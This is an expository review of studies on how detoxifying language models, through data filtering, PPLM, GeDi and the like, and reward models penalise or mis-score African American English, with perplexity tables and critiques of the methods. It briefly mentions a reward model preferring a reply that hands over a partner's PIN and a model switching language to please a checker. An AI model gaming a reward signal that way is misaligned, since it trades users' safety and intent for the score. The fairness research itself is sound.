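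Soldaini and colleagues found the opposite effect in Dolma, where stricter filtering generally improved their test models. They deleted sentences rather than documents, used different classifiers and tests, and had enough text that even the strict filter left plenty for each test model. The effect of filtering on performance therefore seems to depend on the method and on how much data a developer can spare.

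Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should keep toxic text in the training data, so that models learn to recognize it, and discourage toxic output later. *Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to filter anyway, because its filtered models lacked certain unwanted capabilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore those capabilities. If the same holds for dialects, one lost to a careless filter could be hard to restore with a little extra training, though the paper didn't test this.

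The averages in the table don't show whether the losses were equal for all users. Even if the average loss is 2%, the loss for AAE speakers could be much larger. Longpre and colleagues didn't test their models on AAE, but Welbl and colleagues, who filtered C4 with Perspective in a similar way, tested theirs on it.

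## Does detoxification make models worse at minority dialects?

In the two studies that tested this directly, detoxification made models worse at predicting African American English (AAE), and the decline was larger than for mainstream English. Both studies date from 2021, and their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on a large model, or on any model from 2024 to 2026.

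In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of detoxifying a finished model. They used matched tweets and asked people to rate the results. Welbl and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective API and trained new, larger models on what was left.

### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu and colleagues started with GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. All four methods used Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people labelled for toxicity. The team dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of labellers had called toxic, because the labellers disagreed too much about them.

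- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). The developer continues ordinary next-token training, but only on comments labelled non-toxic. Nothing in this training tells the model what to avoid. The hope is that it forgets toxic language because it no longer sees any. Of the four methods, only this one changes the model's weights.
- Plug and play language models (PPLM). The developer trains a small toxicity classifier on the language model's hidden states, which are the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Before each new token, PPLM calculates which change to those numbers would most reduce the predicted toxicity, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Welbl and colleagues, who also tested PPLM, used 15 repetitions per token and a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions.
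- GeDi. A second, smaller language model estimates, for every possible next token, how likely the text is to be non-toxic if that token comes next. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this estimate raised to a power, ω, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
- Output filtering. The model writes ten continuations, and the system returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic.

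The setting ω controls how strongly GeDi detoxifies. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the smaller model gives them non-toxicity estimates of 0.9 and 0.3. At ω = 0, they stay equally likely. At ω = 1, the first token becomes three times as likely as the second, and at ω = 5 it becomes 243 times as likely. Raising ω therefore amplifies a modest bias in the smaller model exponentially, just as lowering β in reward training amplifies a bias in the reward model.

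### What happened to the models' predictions

For the dialect test, Xu and colleagues used tweets in AAE that an earlier team had paired with mainstream versions written by crowdworkers. They used Perspective to separate the toxic pairs from the non-toxic ones. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and that Perspective classified as non-toxic. Then they measured perplexity on each set for models detoxified with DAPT, PPLM and GeDi. They left out output filtering, which acts only after the model has generated its text.

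Perplexity on toxic tweets rose sharply, as intended. It also rose on harmless tweets, especially those that were in AAE or mentioned a minority identity. With PPLM, for example, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. These factors correspond to increases in loss of 0.74 and 1.46.

The tweets with identity mentions didn't have mainstream counterparts, so some of that difference could come from their subject or style. The AAE comparison was fairer because each AAE tweet had a mainstream version with roughly the same meaning.

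Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English. As GeDi's strength, ω, increased, the ratio climbed to almost 400. At that ratio, the model gave the actual next token in AAE, on a geometric average, about one four-hundredth of the probability it gave the actual next token in mainstream English.

That figure comes from an extreme setting, and it measures how well the model predicts existing text more than how well it writes. GeDi's default is ω = 30, but this made perplexity nearly infinite, so the team used 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison. With the same estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, a power of 30 makes one token about 200 trillion times as likely as the other. A system can still write readable text at that setting because it needs only one acceptable token at each step, but perplexity depends on the probability of the exact token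 that a person wrote.

### What people thought of the writing

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the models' writing. They gave the models the first half of each of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream tweets, and had them continue each one for 30 tokens. Three workers compared each continuation from ordinary GPT-2 with one from a detoxified version. They chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic, and which better matched the prompt's style.

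All four methods reduced toxicity, but most also made the text worse. More than 80% of raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant than ordinary GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT made the model less fluent. The detoxified models did even worse on AAE prompts, by all three measures of quality. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, and on that measure raters preferred GeDi only half as often on AAE prompts as on mainstream ones.

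In one published example, the mainstream prompt describes walking up to "this guy disrespecting a female". GeDi continued it with the unfinished but readable "so I said that she shouldn't wear", and continued the AAE version with the incoherent "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

The example also shows a weakness in the comparison. Where the mainstream prompt has "guy", the AAE prompt has the "-a" spelling of the n-word. Davidson and colleagues found that a few such words account for much of the dialect gap in classifiers, and these words may account for much of the gap here too. The test doesn't show whether a detoxified model would do as badly on AAE that differed from mainstream English only in its grammar.

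Fifty prompts per dialect is also a small sample. If raters had preferred GeDi on 20% of mainstream prompts and 10% of AAE prompts, that would be ten prompts versus five, a difference that could easily occur by chance. The results are more convincing because the difference is in the same direction on every measure, although the measures share the same prompts and raters.

Xu and colleagues don't report whether any of the raters spoke AAE. Raters who didn't might have marked down a continuation for being in AAE. That would probably have lowered ordinary GPT-2's ratings more than those of the detoxified versions, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

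### Filtering the data before training

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, the web dataset described in the previous section. They also trained three models of the same size, each on a version of C4 with every document above a certain Perspective score removed. They trained all four models for the same number of steps.

The table gives the loss on documents that Perspective scored as least toxic (below 0.1) and most toxic (0.5 or higher). The last column comes from LAMBADA, which tests how well a model uses a long passage.

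| Training data | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts with a flagged continuation | Loss, least toxic | Loss, most toxic | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard C4 | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

Without filtering, 44% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one flagged continuation in 25 tries. The mildest filter cut this to 28%, with little effect on ordinary text. The strictest filter cut it to 17%, but raised the model's overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

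To measure dialect coverage, the team sampled 10,000 tweets that Blodgett's program had classified as AAE or white-aligned English with a probability above 0.8. The standard model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53, a perplexity of about 250) than on white-aligned tweets (4.77, a perplexity of about 120). Filtering raised the loss on both, but by more on AAE.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in text about different groups. They used sentences from Wikipedia, which are unlikely to be rude or in dialect. The standard model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering it was worse on the sentences about women. The loss also rose more for sentences about Asian, African and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. It rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the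 standard model had predicted those best.

These comparisons probably understate the total effect of filtering on AAE, because the standard model's training data had already been filtered. The C4 blocklist had removed a large share of the pages that Dodge and colleagues classified as AAE, so the study measures only the further damage from filtering with Perspective.

Perspective's scores for the test tweets fit the idea that its bias was responsible. AAE tweets scored 0.36 on average and white-aligned tweets 0.26, and 27.9% of the AAE tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. However, the experiment used much lower thresholds than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the team considered advisable for moderation. Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias had focused on the higher scores, so a filter with a more typical threshold might do less damage.

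### Did AAE speakers also get less toxic replies?

Detoxification did make the model worse at minority dialects, at least by automatic scores, and human ratings point the same way. Welbl and colleagues gave the standard model and the most strictly filtered one prompts from the same two sets of tweets. They used Perspective to score 25 continuations of each prompt, and human raters judged 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

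| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | Mainstream prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one continuation flagged by Perspective | Standard | 72% | 59% |
| | Filtered | 22% | 14% |
| Average human rating (0 = not toxic, 1 = toxic) | Standard | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By Perspective's scores, AAE prompts led to 1.2 times as much toxicity as the other prompts before filtering and 1.6 times as much after. The human raters saw no such gap in either model. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from Perspective itself.

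The human ratings are imprecise. The drop for AAE prompts, from 0.11 to 0.02, is slightly less than two standard errors, and the drop for mainstream prompts is smaller. But there is no sign in the ratings that AAE speakers missed out on the benefit of detoxification. The filtered model was worse at AAE, but it was also probably less likely to answer AAE with abuse.

The raters may have counted some harmless AAE as toxic, because nobody had told them about the dialect or reclaimed slurs. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also argue that a language model generally shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, because it doesn't belong to the group that reclaimed them. On that view, some language that detoxification removes is harmless from a person but unwelcome from a chatbot. This argument doesn't apply to habitual "be" or a missing copula, and it doesn't justify making a model worse at reading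 AAE.

### What was left for the classifier to flag

After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Detoxification had removed much of the real toxicity, so false positives made up a growing share of what Perspective still flagged.

The word "gay", for example, appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. The share mentioning "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

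Other false positives were unrelated to identity. Perspective scored a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" at 0.90, and an advertisement for music lessons that mentioned a bassoon and "spiccato", a way of bowing a string instrument, at 0.95. Several published examples contain words that begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, so the classifier may have been reacting to word fragments.

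Welbl and colleagues conclude that lowering the automatic score further might not reduce real toxicity at all. A developer who kept tightening the filter at this stage would mainly remove Perspective's false positives, while dialect coverage would keep getting worse.

### Loss can miss a severe bias

A large increase in loss on AAE is good evidence of damage, but a small increase doesn't rule damage out. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering.

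Suppose a model writes text *x* with probability *p*(*x*). A filter accepts the text with probability *c*(*x*), and the model tries again whenever the filter rejects it. To prevent an endless loop, the filter accepts even the worst text with some tiny probability ε. The probability that the whole system produces *x* is then

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the share of all drafts that the filter accepts. Since *c*(*x*) is at least ε and *Z* is at most 1, *p*′(*x*) is at least ε × *p*(*x*). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives

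new loss ≤ old loss + (−ln ε)/*n*.

Now suppose the filter accepts only one AAE text in 100 million, so that ε = 10⁻⁸ and −ln ε is 18.4. The system would almost never write in AAE. Yet its average loss per token on a 1,000-token AAE document would rise by at most 0.018, too little for anyone to notice. The rise is so small because the filter penalizes the document only once, and the loss averages that penalty over all 1,000 tokens.

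The limit is looser for short texts. For a 20-token tweet, the loss could rise by up to 0.92. Tweets are therefore a more sensitive test of this kind of bias than long documents, though a small increase on tweets still wouldn't rule the bias out.

When the team measured a real output filter that picked the best of four drafts, the loss on their Wikipedia sentences rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. These increases are small and similar across groups, but the proof shows that a far more biased filter could score almost as well on this measure.

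Filtering training data has a similar problem. A model that learned perfectly from filtered text would have the same probabilities as an unfiltered model with the same filter on its outputs, so its loss could also look normal while it avoided a dialect. But real models don't learn perfectly, and the increases in loss on AAE were large enough to detect.

Loss can also overstate the harm, because a model that predicts the wording of AAE tweets badly might still understand an AAE speaker's question and answer it well. Xu and colleagues suggest that detoxified models struggle to understand AAE, but their only direct evidence is that the models' continuations went off topic. Neither study gave the models questions or tasks in AAE.

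### Could something other than the classifier's bias explain the gap?

The two studies give strong evidence that detoxification reduced dialect coverage, but weaker evidence that the classifiers' errors caused this, because neither compared a biased classifier with a less biased one on the same model. Several other factors could have contributed.

Xu and colleagues detoxified their models with online comments but tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this difference probably accounts for part of the rise in perplexity. An experiment by Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, suggests that the effect can be substantial. They continued training one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on non-toxic Wikipedia comments and another on non-toxic web text. Training on the comments raised perplexity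 on text like the model's original training data by 13% without reducing toxicity, while training on the web text raised it by only 2%.

The change of domain would affect tweets in both dialects, but not necessarily equally. Mainstream tweets may resemble online comments more than AAE tweets do. If so, training on any comments, toxic or not, would make a model worse at AAE. A control model trained on a random sample of comments would have tested this for DAPT, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. Such a control wouldn't answer the question for PPLM and GeDi, which don't change the main model's weights.

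The amount of data is a similar problem in Welbl and colleagues' study. Their strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and losing that much text at random might also hurt a rare dialect more than a common one. They saw no sign that the models had overfitted to the smaller datasets, but they don't report results for a model trained on a random 22% of C4.

The models were already worse at AAE before detoxification, and any change to a model might hurt its performance more on text it handles poorly. Both studies account for the initial gap by measuring how much it grew. The Wikipedia results are the best evidence against this explanation, since before detoxification the models did equally well on sentences about women and men, and their loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans was the lowest for any ethnic group.

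Some of the AAE tweets may really have been toxic. Welbl and colleagues didn't sort their tweets by toxicity, but on web pages, filtering raised the loss by 0.90 for the most toxic pages and 0.17 for the least toxic. If tweets behaved roughly like web pages, the larger share of AAE tweets scoring above 0.5 would add about 0.09 to the dialect gap (0.125 × 0.73). Any of that increase that came from harmless tweets is the damage we are looking for, while the rest is the filter's intended effect on abusive ones.

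Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing non-toxic tweets separately, but they used Perspective to decide which tweets were non-toxic. If Perspective wrongly flagged a harmless AAE tweet, the tweet went into the toxic set, where a rise in perplexity counts as a success. The AAE tweets that stayed in the non-toxic set were the ones with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores, so the measured damage is probably smaller than the actual damage.

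Unlike any of these alternatives, the classifiers' bias easily explains all the results. It is also well documented, so it is probably a large part of the cause, though how large is still unknown.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

The closest follow-up gave a more reassuring result, but it didn't test dialect. Wang and colleagues generated text with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the half that Perspective scored as least toxic, and continued training the model on it. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 59% to 37%. They repeated the Wikipedia test and found that perplexity increased by similar amounts for every group.

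| Sentences about | Perplexity before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 9% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 9% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 9% |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 10% |
| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 9% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 10% |

So a method can reduce toxicity without doing much more harm to text about one group than another. This may not hold for text written in AAE, which is far rarer in training data than standard English about African Americans. A model that rarely writes AAE would also produce little of it when generating its own training text. The team detoxified models with up to 530 billion parameters but report the group comparison only for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

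More recent detoxification papers usually measure side effects other than worse performance on minority dialects. *UniDetox* (2025) reports toxicity, perplexity, accuracy and variety of wording for models with about 7 billion parameters. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) breaks down perplexity by language, but not by dialect. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that its method reduced a Mistral model's toxicity evenly across 13 marginalized groups, but this result doesn't measure how well the model handles the groups' own language.

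The two 2021 studies are still standard references. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites both when it warns that detoxification can suppress dialects and language about identity. It calls for new benchmarks that measure what detoxification preserves as well as what it removes.

Today's models still predict AAE less well than mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real AAE tweets and their mainstream translations. Given the first part of an AAE tweet, all six assigned lower perplexity to a mainstream continuation than to the AAE original. The next table compares each model's perplexity on AAE and mainstream English.

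| Model | AAE | Mainstream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |

These ratios are close to GPT-2's ratio of 3 before detoxification and far below its ratio of 400 under the strongest GeDi setting, which is some evidence that developers haven't made these models that much worse at AAE. The comparison is rough because Google's Gemini wrote the mainstream translations, and language models tend to predict machine-written text easily, which would raise the ratios. More importantly, the same models weren't tested before safety training, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from detoxification and how much from a shortage of AAE in the training data.

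At least some of the models' ability in AAE seems to be intact but underused. The same team calculated the average difference between each model's internal state after AAE and after mainstream English, then added that difference to the model's internal state as it ran. Without retraining, the models chose the AAE continuation of AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Three native speakers, who didn't know which version was which, judged the adjusted output a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original better in about 10%.

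One small comparison goes against the idea that safety training is the main problem in recent models. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version of it on AAE questions. The uncensored version was about 1% less accurate, and its explanations scored 11% higher for reading ease. The researchers consider this a sign of greater bias, because models already gave simpler explanations to AAE speakers than to others. But the comparison used only AAE questions, so the uncensored version may simply write more plainly for everyone. Removing a model's safeguards after training also doesn't recreate the model that would have existed without them.

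Other kinds of training can widen dialect gaps too. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models based on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B before and after developers turned them into chatbots. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player describes it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

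Before this training, the models did about equally badly on all three dialects, with a gap of around one percentage point. Afterwards they did better on all three in most cases, but the gap had grown to as much as 17.1 points. In one Mistral model, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Almost all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The later stage, in which it learns from preferences between replies, had much less effect.

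## Do reward models penalize minority dialects?

Reward models often score text differently depending on its dialect, but they don't consistently penalize African American English (AAE). The largest and most uniform penalties appeared when researchers used software rules to turn mainstream text into AAE. When people had written the AAE, some reward models scored it higher than mainstream English and others scored it lower. Nobody appears to have trained a language model against a reward model with a known dialect bias and then checked how much of the bias the language model picked up.

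### How preference pairs train a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a labeller (a person or another language model) picks the better reply in each pair. The reward model learns to give the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one. In the usual method, if the replies score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a labeller would choose the first is 1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), so a reply that scores 0.5 higher than the other has a predicted 62% chance of being chosen.

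Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The trained model has an implicit reward proportional to ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of reply *y* before and after training. Researchers can therefore test a DPO model as if it were a reward model.

Biased labels can give a reward model a dialect bias. Suppose labellers compared equally good replies in AAE and mainstream English, and chose the mainstream one 60% of the time. A reward model that accurately fit those labels would score AAE replies lower by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under the KL formula given earlier, with β = 0.1, that gap would cut AAE's share of replies from 10% to about 0.2%.

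But labellers can rarely make that comparison, because public preference data contain very little AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) ran Blodgett's dialect program on the public datasets behind 13 reward models. The average estimated probability of AAE was between 5% and 8%, compared with 39% for human-written AAE. A reward model's scores for AAE may therefore depend more on how the model generalizes from mainstream text than on what labellers thought of the dialect.

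### Seventeen reward models and translated text

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, five of them DPO models. They used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. Some labels for which reply was better came from people, and others from the assumption that a strong model's reply is better than a weak model's.

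The team translated every prompt and reply into AAE using ten rules that changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten that changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation. In earlier tests, three AAE speakers had accepted the results of each grammar rule at least 91% of the time. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated texts made with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

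All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often in African American English than in mainstream English. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant.

Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models may be less useful and less safe for AAE speakers. One of their example prompts asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal higher than the reply "1234", but in AAE it scored "1234" higher. A language model trained on such scores could learn to refuse the request in one dialect and comply in the other.

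The same example suggests another explanation for the drop in accuracy. The rules rewrote the refusal throughout, turning "the" into "deh" and dropping verbs, but "1234" contains nothing to translate. The reward model was therefore comparing a reply full of unusual spellings with an unchanged one. A model that interpreted both replies correctly but lowered the score for each odd spelling would make the same mistake. In another published example, the correct answer to a division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong answer, "22.5", stayed the same.

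This can't explain every case. One prompt, which is the same in both dialects, asks how to "kill the lights" in a room. The rules altered both replies, but a reward model still switched from the helpful reply to one that refused to give instructions for "killing lights". Mire and colleagues don't report how often the two replies in a pair changed by different amounts, so we can't tell how much of the 4-point drop comes from this problem.

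### Replies in AAE

The team also compared each reply's scores before and after translation. They report effect sizes, which are the average difference in score divided by a standard deviation, so that models with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 and an average of 0.68.

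All 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in AAE even when the prompt was in AAE, where an AAE reply might seem more fitting. The average effect in favor of mainstream replies was 0.57 for AAE prompts, only slightly smaller than the 0.62 for mainstream English prompts.

Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English, but they didn't train a language model, so they didn't observe any steering. Their results show which reply these reward models would reward, at least when the alternative is AAE generated by rules. The effect sizes don't show how strongly training would shift a language model towards that reply, because that depends on the raw difference in score relative to β.

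Much of the translated text also looks unlike anything an AAE speaker would write. In the published examples, "each other" becomes "eat otha", "types" becomes "tops" and "inclusive" becomes "inclusify". An AAE speaker might well prefer the original text too. Mainstream text with just as many random misspellings would have been a useful control, but the team doesn't report one.

### Text that people wrote

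The clear preference for mainstream English disappeared when Mire and colleagues tested the models on human-written text. They used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in mainstream English, and 346 texts from websites and transcribed speech, paired with counterparts by AAE speakers. Nine reward models scored AAE significantly higher, six did the same for mainstream English, and two showed no significant difference. The average effect slightly favored AAE, at 0.07. The three largest effects in favor of AAE, from 0.44 to 0.65, were all in DPO models.

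Reward models score replies to prompts, but these tweets weren't replies to anything, so the team left the prompt blank. Nobody knows how that affects the scores. The crowdworkers' rewrites may also read less naturally than the original tweets, which would favor AAE.

The team then checked whether texts with a higher estimated probability of AAE got lower scores. These texts got lower scores from nine models and higher scores from the other eight. This comparison doesn't match texts by meaning, so it also reflects differences in topic.

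### Ten newer reward models

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, August 2026) tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It used 1,200 reasoning problems in mainstream English, each paired with a version rewritten by AAE speakers. The models scored the same correct answer to both versions, so any difference in score came from the dialect of the question.

Five of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores when the question was in mainstream English, three gave significantly higher scores when it was in AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Which dialect scored higher also varied by task. A positive number in the table means that mainstream questions scored higher on average across all ten models.

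| Task | Average difference in score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Yes |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No |
| Logic | −0.08 | Yes |
| Planning | −0.14 | Yes |

Elle describes these effects as small, with none larger than 0.25. That is true of the averages across the ten models, but opposite preferences partly cancel out in those averages. The published statistics imply an effect of about 0.42 in favor of mainstream questions for one of the ten, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork.

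Elle also had the reward models score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some answers, such as "wanna" and "lil", had appeared only in the AAE texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the mainstream ones. Nine of the ten models gave higher average scores to the AAE words. This is evidence that reward models don't simply subtract points for dialect vocabulary. But the words didn't match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question whatever the dialect.

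Elle says that biases in a reward model propagate into the language model, but doesn't test this. The study's main result may not matter much for reinforcement learning, because a penalty that applies equally to every reply to a prompt cancels out in training. A bias against the dialect of the question matters only if it changes the scores of some replies more than others. Elle scored only one reply per question, so the study can't show whether it does.

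### Why do the two studies disagree?

The next table counts the reward models that gave significantly higher scores to each variety.

| Test | Who or what produced the AAE | Mainstream higher | AAE higher | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues: replies | Translation rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues: replies to AAE prompts | Translation rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues: tweets and other texts, no prompt | People | 6 | 9 | 2 |
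| Elle: questions with identical answers | People | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The translation rules are the most likely explanation for the difference. Reward models agreed with each other only on rule-generated AAE, and both tests with human-written AAE had mixed results. The difference doesn't have to come from newer models, because the older models in *Rejected Dialects* also gave mixed results on human-written text.

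However, the tests also differ in that the rule-made AAE was in the replies, while the human-written AAE was in the questions or stood alone. Reward models may penalize a reply in AAE, even if a person wrote it, because almost all the good replies in their training data were in mainstream English. Nobody has tested this with AAE replies that people wrote to real prompts, although Mire and colleagues recommend collecting them. This is the most important missing test because reward models score replies during training.

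Even on human-written AAE, 15 of the 17 older models and eight of the ten newer ones gave significantly different scores to the two varieties. Developers therefore can't assume their reward model is neutral, or predict the direction of its bias from another developer's model. The drop in accuracy also remains unexplained, and the newer results neither confirm nor contradict it, because Elle didn't check whether reward models could still pick the better of two replies.

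### Biased labels or a biased starting point?

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so its biases may come from that text rather than from the preference labellers.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. They studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom". More broadly, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The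 Llama and Gemma language models had the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models.

The team then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest early in training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then persisted. Closing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after that much training. Because the experiment was controlled, it is strong evidence that the starting model can leave a lasting bias, although it tested values rather than dialects.

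One result in *The Dialect Tax* suggests that dialect preferences can depend on the starting model too. The research institute Ai2 released two reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, one starting from the raw pretrained model and the other from the version Meta trained to follow instructions. On average, the first scored mainstream questions 0.41 higher than AAE questions, while the second scored AAE questions 0.19 higher. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments of Christian and colleagues, because Ai2 may have changed other things between the two models.

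Preference data with almost no AAE would also do little to correct any bias against it that the starting model had already learned. If most of the bias comes from that model, hiring better labellers for the same mainstream replies won't help much, and if it comes from the labellers, changing the starting model won't help. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing the labels and the starting model separately and measuring how each change affects the reward model's scores for AAE.

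### When a language model does the labelling

Many developers use language models to label preference pairs, which could introduce dialect bias even if no person compares the dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three language models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their mainstream versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the AAE versions more negatively than the mainstream ones when they rated each tweet alone, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together.

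Preference labelling also compares texts side by side, so a developer who checks a labelling model on single texts could underestimate its bias. However, the amplification didn't appear consistently across other versions of Llama. The test may also exaggerate the bias that occurs in practice. When two tweets mean the same thing, wording is almost the only basis for rating them differently, whereas two real replies usually differ in content too.

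Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, similar information made people more lenient, but those people also got an explanation of some AAE words, while the models apparently got only the dialect's name.

### What survives preference training?

To prove that language models inherit dialect bias from reward models, a researcher could train copies of one language model against reward models that differ only in that bias, then compare the copies. In the closest experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, a small model switched to Chinese after a checker rejected every correct answer in English. Most other evidence comes from finished models and can be consistent with inheritance without proving it.

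*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after preference training, but it studied bias against transgender and nonbinary people, not dialects. It tested four models, all now old, with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, each at several stages of training. Some versions went straight from pretraining to DPO, while others had supervised fine-tuning first.

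The models continued 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier marked which continuations showed negative regard for the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for men and women.

| Model | Pretrained | After DPO alone | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
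| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. When DPO followed fine-tuning, the gap was larger than in the pretrained model in three of four cases. Training meant to make these models helpful and harmless often failed to remove the bias and sometimes made it worse.

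In Llama 13B, most of the increase happened during fine-tuning, before the model had seen a rejected reply. Ryan and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning caused almost all of the growing gap between English dialects, and preference training very little. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone can teach a model the harmful content in some of them. They didn't train on different preference data, so they couldn't separate the effect of the data from biases the models already had.

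The classifier that measured negative regard may also have made mistakes. One continuation it rated as very negative described a bigender person as "living a lie, afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her". "Living a lie" is demeaning, but the rest describes a fear of discrimination. Social rejection and hardship were among the most common themes in continuations that became more negative, and describing someone's hardship doesn't necessarily show contempt for them.

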